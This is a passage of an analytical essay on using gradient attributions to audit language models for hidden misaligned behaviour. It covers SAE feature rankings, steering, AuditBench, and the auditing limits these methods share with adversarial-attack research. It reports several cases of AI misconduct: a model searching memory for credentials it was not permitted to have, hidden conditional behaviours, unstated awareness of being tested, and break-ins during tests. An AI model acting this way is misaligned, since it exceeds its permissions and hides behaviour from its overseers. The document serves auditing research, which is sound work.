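Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that also suggest checks for attributions. One is that random search finds adversarial examples when gradient attacks do not. The equivalent in an audit would be that patching random components with low scores has large effects. Another warning sign is that an attack without access to the gradient outperforms one with access. An auditor should be similarly concerned if a gradient-free ranking finds important components that the gradient ranking missed.

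A gradient can be unreliable even when it shows none of the warning signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the five signs from the 2018 paper as a conclusive test, since some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show them. The checking procedure above has the same limitation.

Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack defeats a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Similarly, one finite effect can prove that a model uses a feature, but proving that it never does requires an argument about all inputs.

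The comparison also suggests that auditors need better gradients than attackers do. An attacker can take thousands of small steps with an approximate gradient, and a wrong answer from the classifier proves that the attack worked. Attribution patching estimates an effect from one gradient, and the score doesn't show whether the estimate is right. People can also manipulate gradient explanations, so an auditor can't assume that errors are accidental.

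### Attributions in published audits

The clearest success for gradient attribution in a published investigation comes from OpenAI, where Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Testing each of the SAE's roughly 2 million features exactly would have taken too much compute.

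Researchers collected 35 pairs of responses, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer from the model to the same prompt. They ranked features by how much more attribution they received for the misaligned answer than for the aligned one, then tested the top 100 by *steering*, which adds a feature to the model's activations or suppresses it while the model writes. Steering many of these features changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. The attribution ranking found more such features than a ranking by how much each feature's activation differed between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

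A second investigation used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. The same feature, associated with provocative language, topped both rankings. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

The choice of prompts probably helped, because a model that varies its answer is less likely to be on a plateau than one that always gives the same answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their estimate is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid and suggest IG or LRP for such cases, though they used the plain version. Their success is therefore good evidence that gradients work near a boundary, but weak evidence that they work for models that behave consistently until a rare condition occurs.

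In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, Anthropic states that it used gradient attributions "in some cases" to identify causally important SAE features. It also used steering to test whether features that correlated with bad behaviour affected that behaviour.

One steering result shows how a gradient could mislead an auditor. An early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do the task by ordinary means, but strengthening the feature also made the search less common, because the model refused to continue more often. If a behaviour becomes less common whether a feature is suppressed or strengthened, the original model is near a peak, where the slope is close to zero. The feature could therefore get a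 low gradient score even though large changes in either direction strongly affect the behaviour.

Anthropic had less success explaining how training had changed such behaviour. The causal effects of individual features often changed during training, and Anthropic found it hard to link changes in behaviour to particular features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data was more useful.

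Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These graphs freeze attention, so they leave out the query-key path. The audit also used a method that translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this method helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods.

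The results from *AuditBench* suggest that auditors should not rely on internal tools alone. Across the benchmark, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated varied prompts and did not examine activations. But internal tools can help find some conditional behaviours. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features.

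Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses context-dependent misalignment separately from misalignment that is present in every context, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that investigations of misaligned behaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decision. The user's employer is one such factor in the two-branch model.

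### Checking only the top of the list

The argument for using gradients as a first filter is mainly practical. Testing millions of features exactly is rarely feasible, but the OpenAI results show that attribution can find features worth testing. Exact tests of those features then remove any false positives. This may be enough for an auditor who wants to find at least one cause of a known behaviour.

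An auditor can't rule out a hidden cause by testing only the highest-scoring features, because the filter may have ranked the causal feature too low. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that finding all false negatives would require patching every component, which the filter was meant to avoid. In the OpenAI study, the top 100 features were only 0.005% of the total.

Looking at only one end of a ranking can also miss important features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most after harmful training. Strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. This ranking used differences in activation instead of gradients, but a gradient ranking that keeps only positive scores could miss features that suppress a behaviour.

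The same problem occurred outside interpretability when Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. But the method for selecting transcripts had missed some that belonged in the search, including one that contained a fourth incident, so reading the selected transcripts more carefully could not have revealed it.

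Anthropic then started again with about 481 million transcripts. A broad first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Checking whether a filter recovers known cases is a useful test, and an auditor can apply it to attributions by training a hidden condition into a copy of the model. If the attribution ranking misses that condition, the auditor shouldn't trust it to rule out others. Finding the condition is evidence only that the ranking works for similar conditions and for prompts like those in the test.
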